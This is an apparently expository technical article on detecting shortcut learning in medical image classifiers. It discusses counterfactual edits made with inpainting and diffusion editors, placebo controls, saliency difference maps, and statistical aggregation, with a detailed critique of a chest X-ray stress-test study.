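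Nauta and colleagues trained their inpainting network only on images without patches, so that it would learn to paint skin. They also widened the outlines of the patches, because the network might have used a few leftover coloured pixels to paint the patch back in.

When Nauta and colleagues removed the patches from benign images, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of cases, by 0.268 on average, and 21.1% of the images crossed the threshold. This effect was much smaller than that of pasting patches into malignant images. A benign lesion still looks benign without the patch, so the classifier has other evidence for the same answer, whereas a patch in a malignant image conflicts with the evidence from the lesion. Nauta and colleagues also suspect that patches tend to occur in easier benign images. A researcher who had only removed patches would have underestimated how dangerous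 the shortcut was.

### Rewriting the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit an X-ray, software adds noise until only the rough structure is left. The model then removes the noise step by step, while a text prompt or a classifier steers it towards the desired feature, such as a pacemaker. The added pacemaker can fit the patient's anatomy and the film's exposure. However, the model redraws the whole image, so every part changes at least slightly unless the edit is restricted further.

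*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses an automatically generated mask to limit unintended changes. Its method, FastDiME, steers the edit with a classifier that detects the suspected shortcut. From about halfway through the process, it marks the areas where the emerging image differs most from the original and restores the original everywhere else. The mask therefore follows the largest changes, whether or not they are part of the pacemaker.

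Their test for shortcuts has three steps:

1. Train several classifiers for the same diagnosis on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases have the suspected shortcut.
2. Take a balanced set of test images and flip the shortcut in each one, removing it where it is present and adding it where it is absent.
3. Measure how much each classifier's confidence changes.

In the 50% training set, the shortcut gives no information about the diagnosis. The table shows the average absolute change in confidence.

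| Prediction | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The effect grows with the strength of the planted correlation in all four cases, as expected. But adding or removing the pacemaker still changed confidence by 0.12 for the classifier trained without a planted correlation. Much of that change was probably caused by the edit itself rather than by the pacemaker.

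The signed averages are more informative than the unsigned ones. For the classifier trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered confidence by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, both averages were within 0.02 of zero because the rises and falls cancelled. For the classifier trained at 75%, removal lowered confidence by 0.14, which is clearly different from the balanced classifier's result. The unsigned averages for these two classifiers, 0.15 and 0.12, are hard to tell apart.

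### Two masks instead of one

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) restricts the edit more explicitly. A person supplies an "edit mask" for the region that must change and a "keep mask" for the region that must not. The editor first records the noise that would let it reproduce the original image. As it removes the noise again, it follows the text prompt only inside the edit mask, and after each step it restores the recorded original inside the keep mask. Anything outside both masks may change slightly to keep the image coherent.

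The reason for this design is that two existing editors had failed on X-rays. The first, LANCE, uses a text prompt and no mask. When asked to remove a collapsed lung, it often removed the chest drain as well, because drains treat collapsed lungs and the two usually appear together in the training data. When asked to remove signs of COVID-19, it also removed the marker showing the patient's left or right side and reduced the contrast. The other editor, DiffEdit, uses a single mask and can't change anything outside it. When it added a cloudy area to a lung, it left a visible gap between that area and the edge of the heart.

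Pérez-García and colleagues also measured how well each editor preserved the outline of the lungs. They edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, had a model trace the lungs in the edited images, and compared its tracings with the original outlines on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The score was 95.5 for unedited images, 93.9 after editing with RadEdit and 80.1 after editing with LANCE, when both editors used the same method of recording noise.

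They then used RadEdit to test for shortcuts. Their real test set had only 16 X-rays with a chest drain but no collapsed lung, so they made 628 more by editing the collapsed lung out of other X-rays and keeping the drain. A classifier trained on data where drains and collapsed lungs nearly always occurred together was right on 93.3% of the real test images but 17.9% of the edited ones.

Unnatural edits could also have caused such a drop, so Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, trained on other data to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so poor editing can't explain most of the first classifier's failure. They attribute the 12-point drop to a mild reliance on drains, although flaws in the edits could have contributed.

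A keep mask helps only if the feature to add and the feature to protect are in different places. A pacemaker's leads run into the heart, so a mask that protects the whole heart would also block the ends of the leads. RadEdit also works on a compressed version of the image, where each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels, so even the protected region can change slightly when the software turns the result back into pixels. Pérez-García and colleagues accept that no generative editor can fully rule out unwanted changes.

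### New edges and unnatural texture

A pasted pacemaker has a cut edge, and a filled region may be smoother than the tissue around it. A classifier trained on images without these artifacts may respond to them. Saliency would then rise around the device, and the map could be faithful to the classifier, but it would show a response to bad editing instead of a shortcut.

The skin study shows how large this effect may be. Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of all the training images and trained a new classifier on the result. This classifier had never seen a patch, so it could not have learned to treat patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Yet pasting patches into malignant images changed its predictions by 0.206 on average and moved 33.5% of the images across the threshold.

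They suggest that the patches were unlike anything in its training data. If the original classifier reacted to the novelty the same way, the shortcut would account for only a little over half of its average change of 0.462. This comparison is rough because the models differ and the original had seen plenty of patches, but it shows why a large output change after a paste is weak evidence on its own.

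### Small changes across the whole image

Most current diffusion editors, including RadEdit, use an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the image, the diffusion model edits the compressed version, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. This process loses fine detail such as sensor noise, even far from the edit. For the autoencoders tested in *Déjà-VAE* (2026), images that were encoded and decoded had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28 to 37 decibels relative to the originals, which is a typical error of about 4 to 10 grey levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

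These changes are hard to see, but a classifier can rely on them. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied software that detects AI-edited photos. One detector flagged 91% of real, unedited photos as fake after they had gone through an autoencoder. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the rate by about one percentage point. Encoding and decoding accounted for 97% of the change in the background's mix of coarse and fine detail.

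Such detectors are an extreme case because they are trained to find traces of generation. A classifier for enlarged hearts is less likely to respond to missing sensor noise, but its saliency map could still change all over the image because every pixel it receives is slightly different.

A simple remedy is to copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. When Nebioglu and colleagues did this, the same detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%, close to guessing. *CLEAR* (2026), a method for making edits that change a classifier's prediction, includes this step in the editing itself. Copying the pixels back also makes the difference map easier to interpret. If the pixels over the heart are identical in both images and their saliency still changes, the cause must be the network's response to the edited region. However, the copied pixels may leave a seam, a new edge of the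 kind just described.

### Features that come along uninvited

A generative model learns which things occur together. If most pacemaker patients in its training data have enlarged hearts, it may enlarge the heart when it adds the device. In Cooke and colleagues' study, unrequested enlarged hearts were most common when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs, appearing in 92% of those images.

Weng and colleagues call this an important limitation of their method. To reduce it in the medical experiments, they trained the classifier that steers the edit only on patients with the disease. If every patient has an enlarged heart, heart size is less useful for telling who has a pacemaker, so the classifier is less likely to steer the edit towards a larger heart.

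Copying back the original pixels outside the edited region removes unwanted changes there, but it doesn't undo changes to the heart if the heart is inside that region.

### The placebo edit

A placebo edit goes through the same editing process but adds nothing, or adds something the model is known to ignore. If the placebo changes the output or the map as much as the real edit does, the real edit's effect is not evidence of a shortcut.

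Nauta and colleagues ran two controls of this kind. In the first, they filled random oval regions of test images without patches with generated skin. The changes in predicted probability centred on zero, with a slight shift towards benign, and the share of cancers caught fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. But a random region is not always neutral. The predicted probability changed by 0.2 or more for a few images, and in many of these the fill had covered part of the lesion. In a few others, it had erased ruler marks, which occur more often beside malignant lesions and may be another shortcut.

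The second control used the malignant images again, but with skin filling the area that each pasted patch had covered. The large drops in probability did not appear, so the patches had not caused them by hiding something important.

Neither control puts a foreign object with a sharp outline into the image, so neither shows how much the pasted patches' edges and strange colours mattered. Pasting in an oval of plain skin from another photo would have matched the edges more closely. For a pacemaker cut from another patient's X-ray, a comparable placebo is a piece of that patient's chest without the device, cut to the same outline and pasted in the same place. For a diffusion editor, the researcher can use the same mask and settings with a prompt that describes the original image.

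The placebo fits easily into the calculation of the difference map. If $x^{0}$ is the placebo copy, subtracting its difference map from that of the real edit gives

$$\big[M_i(x^{+}) - M_i(x)\big] - \big[M_i(x^{0}) - M_i(x)\big] = M_i(x^{+}) - M_i(x^{0}).$$

Comparing the edited copy with the placebo copy is enough, because the original cancels out. For small changes across the whole image, the placebo copy is the original passed through the same autoencoder before its map is computed, so that both images lose much the same fine detail.

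One placebo may happen to land on something important, as the ruler marks show, so it is better to use many. Suppose a researcher makes 19 placebo edits of an X-ray and the real edit changes the output more than any of them. If the real edit were no different from the placebos, this would happen only one time in 20.

Placebo edits can't reveal unintended changes that the editor makes only when it adds the feature. If the editor enlarges the heart whenever it draws a pacemaker, the heart will stay its normal size in the placebo copy, and the researcher will attribute the effect of the larger heart to the pacemaker. The researcher has to look for such changes directly, for example by measuring the width of the heart in both images or asking a radiologist to compare them. Cooke and colleagues caution that some changes may be too subtle for human readers to see.

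## What did the method show in a study of chest X-ray models?

Most chest X-ray models score an image for several diseases at once, and those diseases often occur together. Cooke and colleagues suspected that such models use one disease as a shortcut for another, so that a patient with any disease gets higher scores for all of them. To test this, they built an editor called RoentMod, added one disease at a time to X-rays of patients who had none, and recorded the scores for the other diseases. They then used saliency maps to check whether the added disease had caused the changes in those scores.

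### The editor and the readers who checked it

RoentMod combines two existing systems without further training. One is RoentGen, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The other is Stable Diffusion's image-to-image procedure, which edits an existing picture to fit a text prompt. RoentMod doesn't use a mask to restrict the edit. A setting called strength, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how much noise the procedure adds to the original. The article lists strength as 4 and guidance, the other main setting, as 0.4, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

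In their September 2025 preprint, Cooke and colleagues list six short final prompts: "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), "edema" (fluid in the lungs), "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung), "middle lobe pneumonia", "hernia" and "left upper lobe mass". Three of them name a fixed place, which matters for the maps.

To validate the editor, Cooke and colleagues took 100 X-rays without findings (abnormalities a radiologist would report) and edited each one eight times, once per disease. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each read 400 of the 800 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. The requested finding was present in 99% of the X-rays edited to show a hernia or a mass, 97% for edema, 93% for effusion, 92% for an enlarged heart and 89% for pneumonia. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%,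 and the researchers dropped both from the rest of the study.

The realism figure is probably too high. The reading form had a column for each disease but none for realism. Readers could write a note if an image looked odd, and the researchers later sorted the notes, so a scan without a note presumably counted as realistic. The researchers also acknowledge in the preprint that the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. For the published version, Cooke and colleagues ran a second round that mixed 504 edited scans with as many real ones, and the readers found 487 of the edited scans (97%) realistic.

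It is less clear whether the rest of the patient stayed the same. The researchers used three image networks to measure how similar each edited scan was to its original, and compared this with real follow-up scans of patients who had developed the disease within two years. The edited scans were closer to the originals than the follow-up scans were according to one network (CLIP), but farther away according to another (InceptionV3). A separate analysis of pixel brightness found changes only in the part of the chest where each disease normally appears. But the readers saw enlarged hearts in scans edited for other diseases, so the analysis probably missed some changes.

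### Adding one finding and scoring six

The stress test used seven images per patient: an original without findings and six copies, each with one added finding. Cooke and colleagues ran them through four publicly available models. Two come from TorchXRayVision, an open library of chest X-ray models, and have the same architecture but different training data. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses.

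Each model gave every image a probability for each of the six findings. A probability of 0.3 can be high for one model and ordinary for another, so the researchers converted each probability to a percentile, its rank among the same model's predictions for the whole cohort. If a scan's hernia score rises from the 30th percentile to the 75th, the change is 45 percentile points. They reported the median change for each of the 36 combinations of added and predicted finding. In 30 of these, the two findings are different.

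| Model | Training data | Effect on findings that were not added |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision (NIH) | One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health | Weaker evidence of shortcuts |
| TorchXRayVision (All) | Four public collections | Strong changes in every finding after adding a mass, an effusion, an enlarged heart or edema |
| ElixrB | MIMIC-CXR and private scans from India and Illinois | Strong changes throughout, with rises of 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and edema |
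| Ark+ | Six public collections | Smallest changes overall, but adding a mass raised every finding by 20 to 58 points |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably rely on shortcuts.

Percentiles make the models comparable, but they can exaggerate a change. Only 191 of the 64,628 NIH scans in the study show a hernia, so a good model gives nearly all of them a hernia probability close to zero. With thousands of scans so close together, a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 could move a scan past a large part of the cohort without affecting any diagnosis. The original scans are also healthier than most of the scans they are ranked against, because only about a fifth of the MIMIC-CXR scans have no findings. Anything that makes an original scan look less clearly normal will therefore tend to raise its rank for several diseases.

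### How the "change in focus" maps were made

For each combination of an added feature and an output score, such as an added mass and the effusion score, Cooke and colleagues picked the ten edited pairs with the highest change in the prediction and the ten with the lowest. For each pair, they computed saliency maps before and after the edit and combined them into a single heat map of the "change in focus". They then averaged the heat maps pixel by pixel for each combination, which gave 36 summary maps.

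They conclude from these maps that when TorchXRayVision (NIH) predicts a finding that was not added, it focuses on the added finding rather than the area where the predicted one would probably be. In the example, when the model scored the image for fluid at the bottom of the right lung, saliency would rise over the mass at the top of the left lung.

The article's main text doesn't specify the saliency method, whether the scores keep their signs, or whether each map was rescaled before the comparison, all of which could change such a picture. Its background section describes saliency maps as typically based on gradients and also cites Grad-CAM, so either method is possible. If the maps are plain gradients, more saliency over the mass would not show that the mass raised the effusion score. Rescaling each map separately is a particular concern because the false loss it can create outside the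 mass could by itself produce the "not the area where the predicted one would be" part of the conclusion.

The "lowest" changes could be those closest to zero or the largest falls. It is also unclear how the two groups of ten were combined. If traces of editing add 0.3 to the saliency over the mass in every pair, and the model's real reliance on the mass adds another 0.8 in only the ten high-change pairs, the average gain is 1.1 in the high group and 0.3 in the low group. Averaging all twenty pairs gives 0.7, which still includes the effect of the traces. Subtracting the low group's average from the high group's gives 0.8, which removes it. Subtraction would be a much better test because the low-change pairs would serve as a control.

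It is also unclear how many models the maps cover. The methods section refers to the predictions of "each model", but 36 maps are exactly enough for one model. The main text describes a result only for TorchXRayVision (NIH), one of the models whose outputs showed less evidence of shortcuts.

### Some of the added findings were real

A rise in the score for an unrequested finding is a mistake only if the finding is absent, and the readers often saw such findings in the edited scans. They saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans edited to show edema and in 35 to 50% of the scans edited to show each of the other findings. They saw edema in 46% of the scans edited to enlarge the heart. A model that raised its score for the unrequested finding in these scans may have been correct.

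Cooke and colleagues excluded scans from the stress test if the readers had called them unrealistic or if the scans had an unintended finding outside the eight diseases in the study. An enlarged heart is one of the eight, so a scan with an added effusion and an accidentally enlarged heart stayed in.

Reporting medians reduces this problem for most combinations. If the heart really grew in 40% of the scans with an added mass, and a model's enlarged-heart score rose in those scans and stayed the same in the rest, the median change would be zero. Medians stop helping once the heart grows in half the scans. With added edema, the enlarged-heart score ought to rise in a typical pair, so that result provides almost no evidence about shortcuts.

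The maps have no such protection, because the researchers chose the pairs by how much the prediction changed. If the editor enlarged some hearts and not others, the ten pairs with the largest increase in the enlarged-heart score are likely to include many in which the heart grew. A faithful map of a model that uses the heart would then show saliency rising there. The reported pattern for TorchXRayVision (NIH) was different, which is evidence for a shortcut, provided that saliency reliably shifts to the heart when the model uses it.

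The readers marked all eight diseases on every scan they read, so one could directly separate correct detections from shortcuts by dropping each scan in which they saw the predicted finding and recalculating the median from the rest. Cooke and colleagues instead compared the models' median predicted probabilities with how often the readers saw each finding. That comparison is useful, but it can't show whether a model's score rose in the scans that had the finding or in those that didn't. According to the article, the readers' labels are publicly available, so someone else could run the stricter analysis.

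### Effects of the editing itself

The stress test has no placebo edit, at least in the main text. RoentGen already had a prompt for a normal X-ray, "no acute cardiopulmonary process", so one would have been easy to make. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind for its own editor, measuring how much the image changes when the editor is told to change nothing.

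The missing placebo matters most for ElixrB and Ark+, which both tended to raise the edema score whatever RoentMod had added. Edema looks like a haze over the lungs, and if RoentMod softens fine texture, it might produce a similar haze in every image. Alternatively, the models may use any disease as a sign of edema, or RoentMod may have added real edema, as it often did with enlarged hearts. Any of these would raise the edema score, but only the first would also raise it after a placebo edit.

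Ark+'s response to an added mass is harder to explain this way. All six edits went through the same process, so a general reaction to editing should appear for all of them. Ark+'s scores changed little overall, but adding a mass raised its score for every finding, including hernia, by at least 20 points. The readers rarely saw medically unrelated findings that nobody had requested, so accidentally added hernias are an unlikely explanation. This is probably the study's best evidence of a shortcut, although adding a mass might also introduce some less visible change.

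Such changes occur with other editors. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) used separate networks to estimate patients' age and race from edited X-rays. Estimated age correlated with true age at 0.89 in real images, but only at 0.48 after editing with RadEdit. They did not test RoentMod. If RoentMod made patients look older, a model that associates age with disease could raise all its scores, and a radiologist checking for the eight diseases would not report the change in apparent age.

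### Which of the maps can support the conclusion

A saliency map can show that a model used the added finding instead of the predicted one only if the two are in different parts of the chest. A mass in the left upper lobe and fluid around the right lung, for example, are far apart. But edema can spread over both lungs and so overlap with pneumonia, masses and the edges of the heart. A hernia in the chest often sits behind the heart. Pneumonia in the middle lobe lies against the heart's right border, so a coarse map might not separate it from the heart.

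Some predicted findings have no expected location. The prompts put every added mass in the left upper lobe, but masses and pneumonia can both occur in any lobe. If the model predicts pneumonia after RoentMod adds a mass, saliency over the mass also falls where pneumonia could be. The model may have mistaken one dense patch of lung for another, which would be a failure to tell two diseases apart and different from learning that sick patients tend to have many findings.

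Saliency outside the expected area is, by itself, weak evidence that a model uses a shortcut. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) reports that saliency maps for reasonably accurate chest X-ray classifiers overlapped little with the areas marked as diseased. But when two radiologists reviewed 240 predictions in that study, the results indicated that the models were generally using the correct features.

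RoentMod also changed the image most where it added the finding, so a saliency method that responds to new edges or contrast would highlight that area even if the model ignored it. In their background section, Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which saliency maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the model's weights. They take this to suggest that the maps capture patterns such as edges instead of how the model decides, but they don't explain why the same problem wouldn't affect their own maps.

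The 36 combinations allow a partial check of whether the maps reflect the model's output or only the edit to its input. For an added mass, one could compare the maps for a predicted finding whose score rose sharply with the maps for one whose score hardly moved. If saliency over the mass increases equally in both, the maps reflect the edit and not the output. This comparison requires maps on a common scale and the same image pairs for both findings, but Cooke and colleagues chose pairs separately for each prediction.

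### Training on the edited scans

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on 65,315 real NIH scans and 136,000 synthetic ones. For each set of synthetic scans, RoentGen generated a normal X-ray and RoentMod made copies of it with one requested finding each. The researchers labeled the unrequested findings using the rates from the reader study, so a scan with added edema had a target of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart. They therefore treated the unrequested enlarged hearts as probably real in training, but in their main argument against the existing models they count any change in an unrequested finding as a likely shortcut.

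The new model did much better on the stress test, but some effects remained. For example, adding edema still raised the median pneumonia score by 23 percentile points. The model also tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, which the researchers attribute to training on images edited by requesting only one finding at a time. Because the model was both trained and tested on RoentMod's images, it may have learned to discount RoentMod's edits in particular.

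Its results on real scans don't have that problem. The table compares its AUC with that of TorchXRayVision (NIH), which was trained only on real NIH scans. Neither model was trained on PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital.

| Finding | NIH, real scans only | NIH, with edited scans | PadChest, real scans only | PadChest, with edited scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
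| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on NIH scans run from about 4 to 14 points. (The abstract's range of 3 to 19% matches the preprint's older table.) On PadChest, five of the six findings improved, most of them slightly. These results are consistent with the new model relying less on shortcuts, but it also had three times as many training images and, through RoentGen, indirect access to what another hospital's scans look like. The main text doesn't report a full-size model trained on as many synthetic scans without the edited copies, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from breaking the link between diseases.

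### What the maps add to the output changes

The preprint contains no saliency maps. It concludes from changes in the models' outputs that all four models probably use shortcuts. These changes establish that RoentMod's edits alter the scores for findings nobody requested, sometimes by more than half the cohort. For a case like Ark+ and the added mass, they also make correct detection and a general reaction to editing unlikely explanations. They can't show whether the model responded to the mass itself or to another change RoentMod made with it.

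If faithful maps showed saliency for Ark+'s hernia score rising only over the left upper lobe, a change in the patient's apparent age would become a less likely explanation. However, the main text describes no maps for Ark+. The maps for TorchXRayVision (NIH) support the researchers' explanation of where the evidence lies, but they add little to the case that the model uses a shortcut, because the saliency method is unnamed and there is no placebo edit.

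## What does averaging maps over many cases show, and what does it hide?

A difference map for one patient is weak evidence of a shortcut, even after a clean edit, because a shortcut affects a model's output on many inputs and the map covers only one. Saliency maps are also noisy, so a bright patch over the pacemaker in a single X-ray may mean little. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, write that checking every map by eye is infeasible when there are many, particularly if a pattern occurs in only a small fraction of the data. Researchers therefore combine maps, often by averaging them, as Cooke and colleagues did to get their 36 summary maps.

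### The pixel-wise average

Let $D_i^{(n)}$ be the value of the difference map at pixel $i$ for the $n$th of $N$ edited pairs. The pixel-wise average is

$$\bar{D}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D_i^{(n)}$$

Suppose adding a pacemaker raises the saliency of one pixel by 0.2 in every patient, but each map also contains unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single map, the noise hides the 0.2 increase. In an average over 100 patients, the noise shrinks to $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, and the increase stands out.

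Only errors that differ from case to case shrink in this way. If the editor leaves a sharp edge around every device and the saliency method highlights edges, the error falls in the same place each time, and an average over 10,000 patients shows it just as brightly as an average over ten. Noise also cancels only if it keeps its sign. If the researcher takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, noise alone produces an average of about 0.4 at every pixel, however many cases there are.

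Averaging saliency maps makes sense only if a given pixel shows the same part of the scene in every image. Frontal chest X-rays roughly meet this condition, but ordinary photos don't. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises ships. Its maps highlight the wheelhouse of some ships and the sails or bow of others, but their average highlights the centre of the image, presumably because photographers put the ship there.

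The maps also need comparable scales. If saliency rises by 0.1 in 99 patients and by 30 in one, the average rise is 0.4, and three quarters of it comes from that one patient. Dividing each map by its own maximum prevents a single patient from dominating the average this way, but it can create false losses of saliency. The median, here 0.1, is less sensitive to extreme cases.

Finally, the changes should have the same sign in different cases, or they will cancel.

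### Different patterns, similar averages

The table shows how saliency at one pixel might change across 100 edited pairs.

| Change at the pixel | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Cases with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 in 20 cases, none in 80 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 20% |
| +0.2 in all 100 cases | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| +1.0 in 50 cases, −1.0 in 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| +1.0 in 10 cases, none in 90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 10% |

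The first two rows have the same average but should be interpreted differently. A strong effect in a fifth of patients suggests that the effect depends on something about those patients, such as the type of scanner or another disease, and the researcher should find out what they have in common. If the effect is weak in every patient, the model may rely slightly on the device in general, or the effect may be an artifact of the editing.

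In the third row, the average shows no apparent change, which could happen if the model treats the device as evidence of disease in some patients and as evidence against it in others.

In the fourth row, a device appears in ten different places, with ten patients for each place. Saliency over the device rises by 1.0 in every patient, but the average rise at each place is only 0.1. Summing over the whole chest would recover the full 1.0, although a heat map would show ten faint patches. With edited pairs, the researcher knows where each device was added and can easily shift the maps so that the devices line up before averaging, which gives 1.0 over the device. The hearts no longer line up after the shift, so an average of the unshifted maps is still useful for changes elsewhere in the chest.

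### Which cases go into the average

The average change in saliency depends on which cases are included. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 edited pairs. In 50 of them, adding a pacemaker raises the output by 2 logits and the saliency over the device by 1.0. In the other 950, it changes neither. The 20 pairs with the largest output change all come from the 50, so their average gain in saliency is 1.0, while the average over all 1,000 pairs is 0.05.

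The average of the 20 maps gives a reasonable picture of where saliency changes when the output rises sharply. It doesn't show how often such rises occur, and a reader could easily mistake it for the model's typical behaviour.

Selecting pairs by output change also guarantees part of the result. With a complete method and a fixed reference input, the pairs with the largest rises in output must gain saliency somewhere, even if bad editing caused the rises, so only the location of the gain is informative.

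A random sample of pairs avoids both problems. A researcher particularly interested in the large changes can sort all the pairs by output change, divide them into ten equal groups and show the average map for each. A gain in saliency over the device that grows steadily from group to group is better evidence than a single bright map from the top group.

### Spread, number of cases and a permutation test

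An average map should come with the number of cases and a second map of the standard deviation at each pixel. In the table of examples, the standard deviation distinguishes the first two rows. A simpler option is to calculate one region score per case, such as the total change over the device, and plot all the scores. A cluster of 80 points at zero and another of 20 at 1.0 would be obvious.

A permutation test checks whether an average change could easily have arisen by chance. If the edit makes no difference to saliency, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and swapping them within a pair merely reverses the sign of that pair's difference map. The test has four steps:

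1. Calculate the average change from the real labels.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and swap the two labels if it lands heads.
3. Recalculate the average, and repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 10,000.
4. Count how many of the shuffled averages are at least as large as the real one.

If $r$ of $n$ shuffles reach the real value, the p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. For example, if none of 10,000 shuffles reaches the real average, the p-value is about 0.0001. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) uses this formula to compare an edit with 1,000 random edits.

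A test that swaps the before and after labels within pairs can't give strong evidence from a very small sample. Five pairs have only $2^5 = 32$ possible labelings. Even if saliency rises by the same amount in all five, two of these labelings (all labels kept and all swapped) give an average change of that size, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/32, or about 0.06. With ten pairs, the minimum is about 0.002.

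Testing every pixel in a map requires a further correction, because about 2,500 of 50,176 pixels would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. For each shuffle, the researcher can record the largest average change anywhere in the map, then compare each pixel's real average change with those maxima. Each shuffle needs to swap the labels of whole maps rather than single pixels because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Alternatively, the researcher can choose one region before looking at the maps and test only its score.

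A measure of spread is still needed alongside the test. A rise of 1.0 in 20 of 100 cases passes easily, since all 20 nonzero changes would be positive in only about one shuffle in a million. A rise of 0.2 in all 100 cases also passes. Equal numbers of +1.0 and −1.0 changes fail, although the edit has a large effect on every case.

The test doesn't show what caused a consistent change either. A sharp edge around every pasted device would give a tiny p-value. The researcher can address this by comparing the edited copy with a placebo copy instead of the original, and swapping the labels "edited" and "placebo".

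### What two X-ray studies averaged

Two well-known studies of shortcuts in chest X-ray models contain averaged pictures, but neither of those pictures is an average of difference maps.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied whether models that detect pneumonia in X-rays work at hospitals other than the ones that supplied the training data. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined test set, so a model that can tell the hospitals apart can score well on that set without detecting signs of the disease.

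The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images. To see which parts of the image it used, they took the 7 by 7 grid from its last convolutional layer and calculated the probability of "NIH" from each cell's activations alone. They then averaged these probabilities over 100 NIH X-rays. Many cells strongly indicated NIH, especially those at the corners of the image. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in an X-ray gave a probability of at least 95% (range 21 to 49).

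The average map showed that the corners mattered, and maps of individual X-rays showed that the network was responding to a metal token that technicians place there. Zech and colleagues had to calculate the individual maps differently because so many cells already pointed to NIH. They subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score and then subtracted the image's mean.

Zech and colleagues concluded that most parts of an X-ray contain signs of its origin. This may be true, but cells in the network's last layer respond to such wide areas that one token could influence many of them. The maps also come from the network that predicts the hospital, not from a pneumonia model. They show that the hospital can be identified from an X-ray, but the evidence that pneumonia models exploit this comes from another experiment, which varied the pneumonia rates at two hospitals in the training data.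 When the rates were 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.860 on new images from those hospitals and 0.650 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When the rates were equal, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732.

DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detect COVID-19. Much of the training data for such models came from one source for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. In the main text of their 2020 preprint, each saliency map is of a single X-ray. Some of these maps highlight side markers, corners or shoulders. The researchers averaged the X-rays themselves within each of four image collections, and these averages show that the side markers and the brightness of the borders differ between collections. Averaging raw images can therefore show that a shortcut is available, but establishing that a model uses it requires examining the model's response.

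The preprint also compares saliency maps before and after a change to one patient's X-ray. The researchers took an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, and the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Judging by the p-value of 0.005, at most 4 of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners raised the output more. This is good evidence about one image, but it doesn't show how often shoulder position matters.

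### Clustering the maps

When a shortcut affects a minority of cases, averaging the maps dilutes its effect, but sorting them into groups can reveal it. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. It uses saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

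SpRAy works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link maps that resemble each other, and look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the network of links. If there are four nearly separate groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.
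5. Look at the maps in each group.

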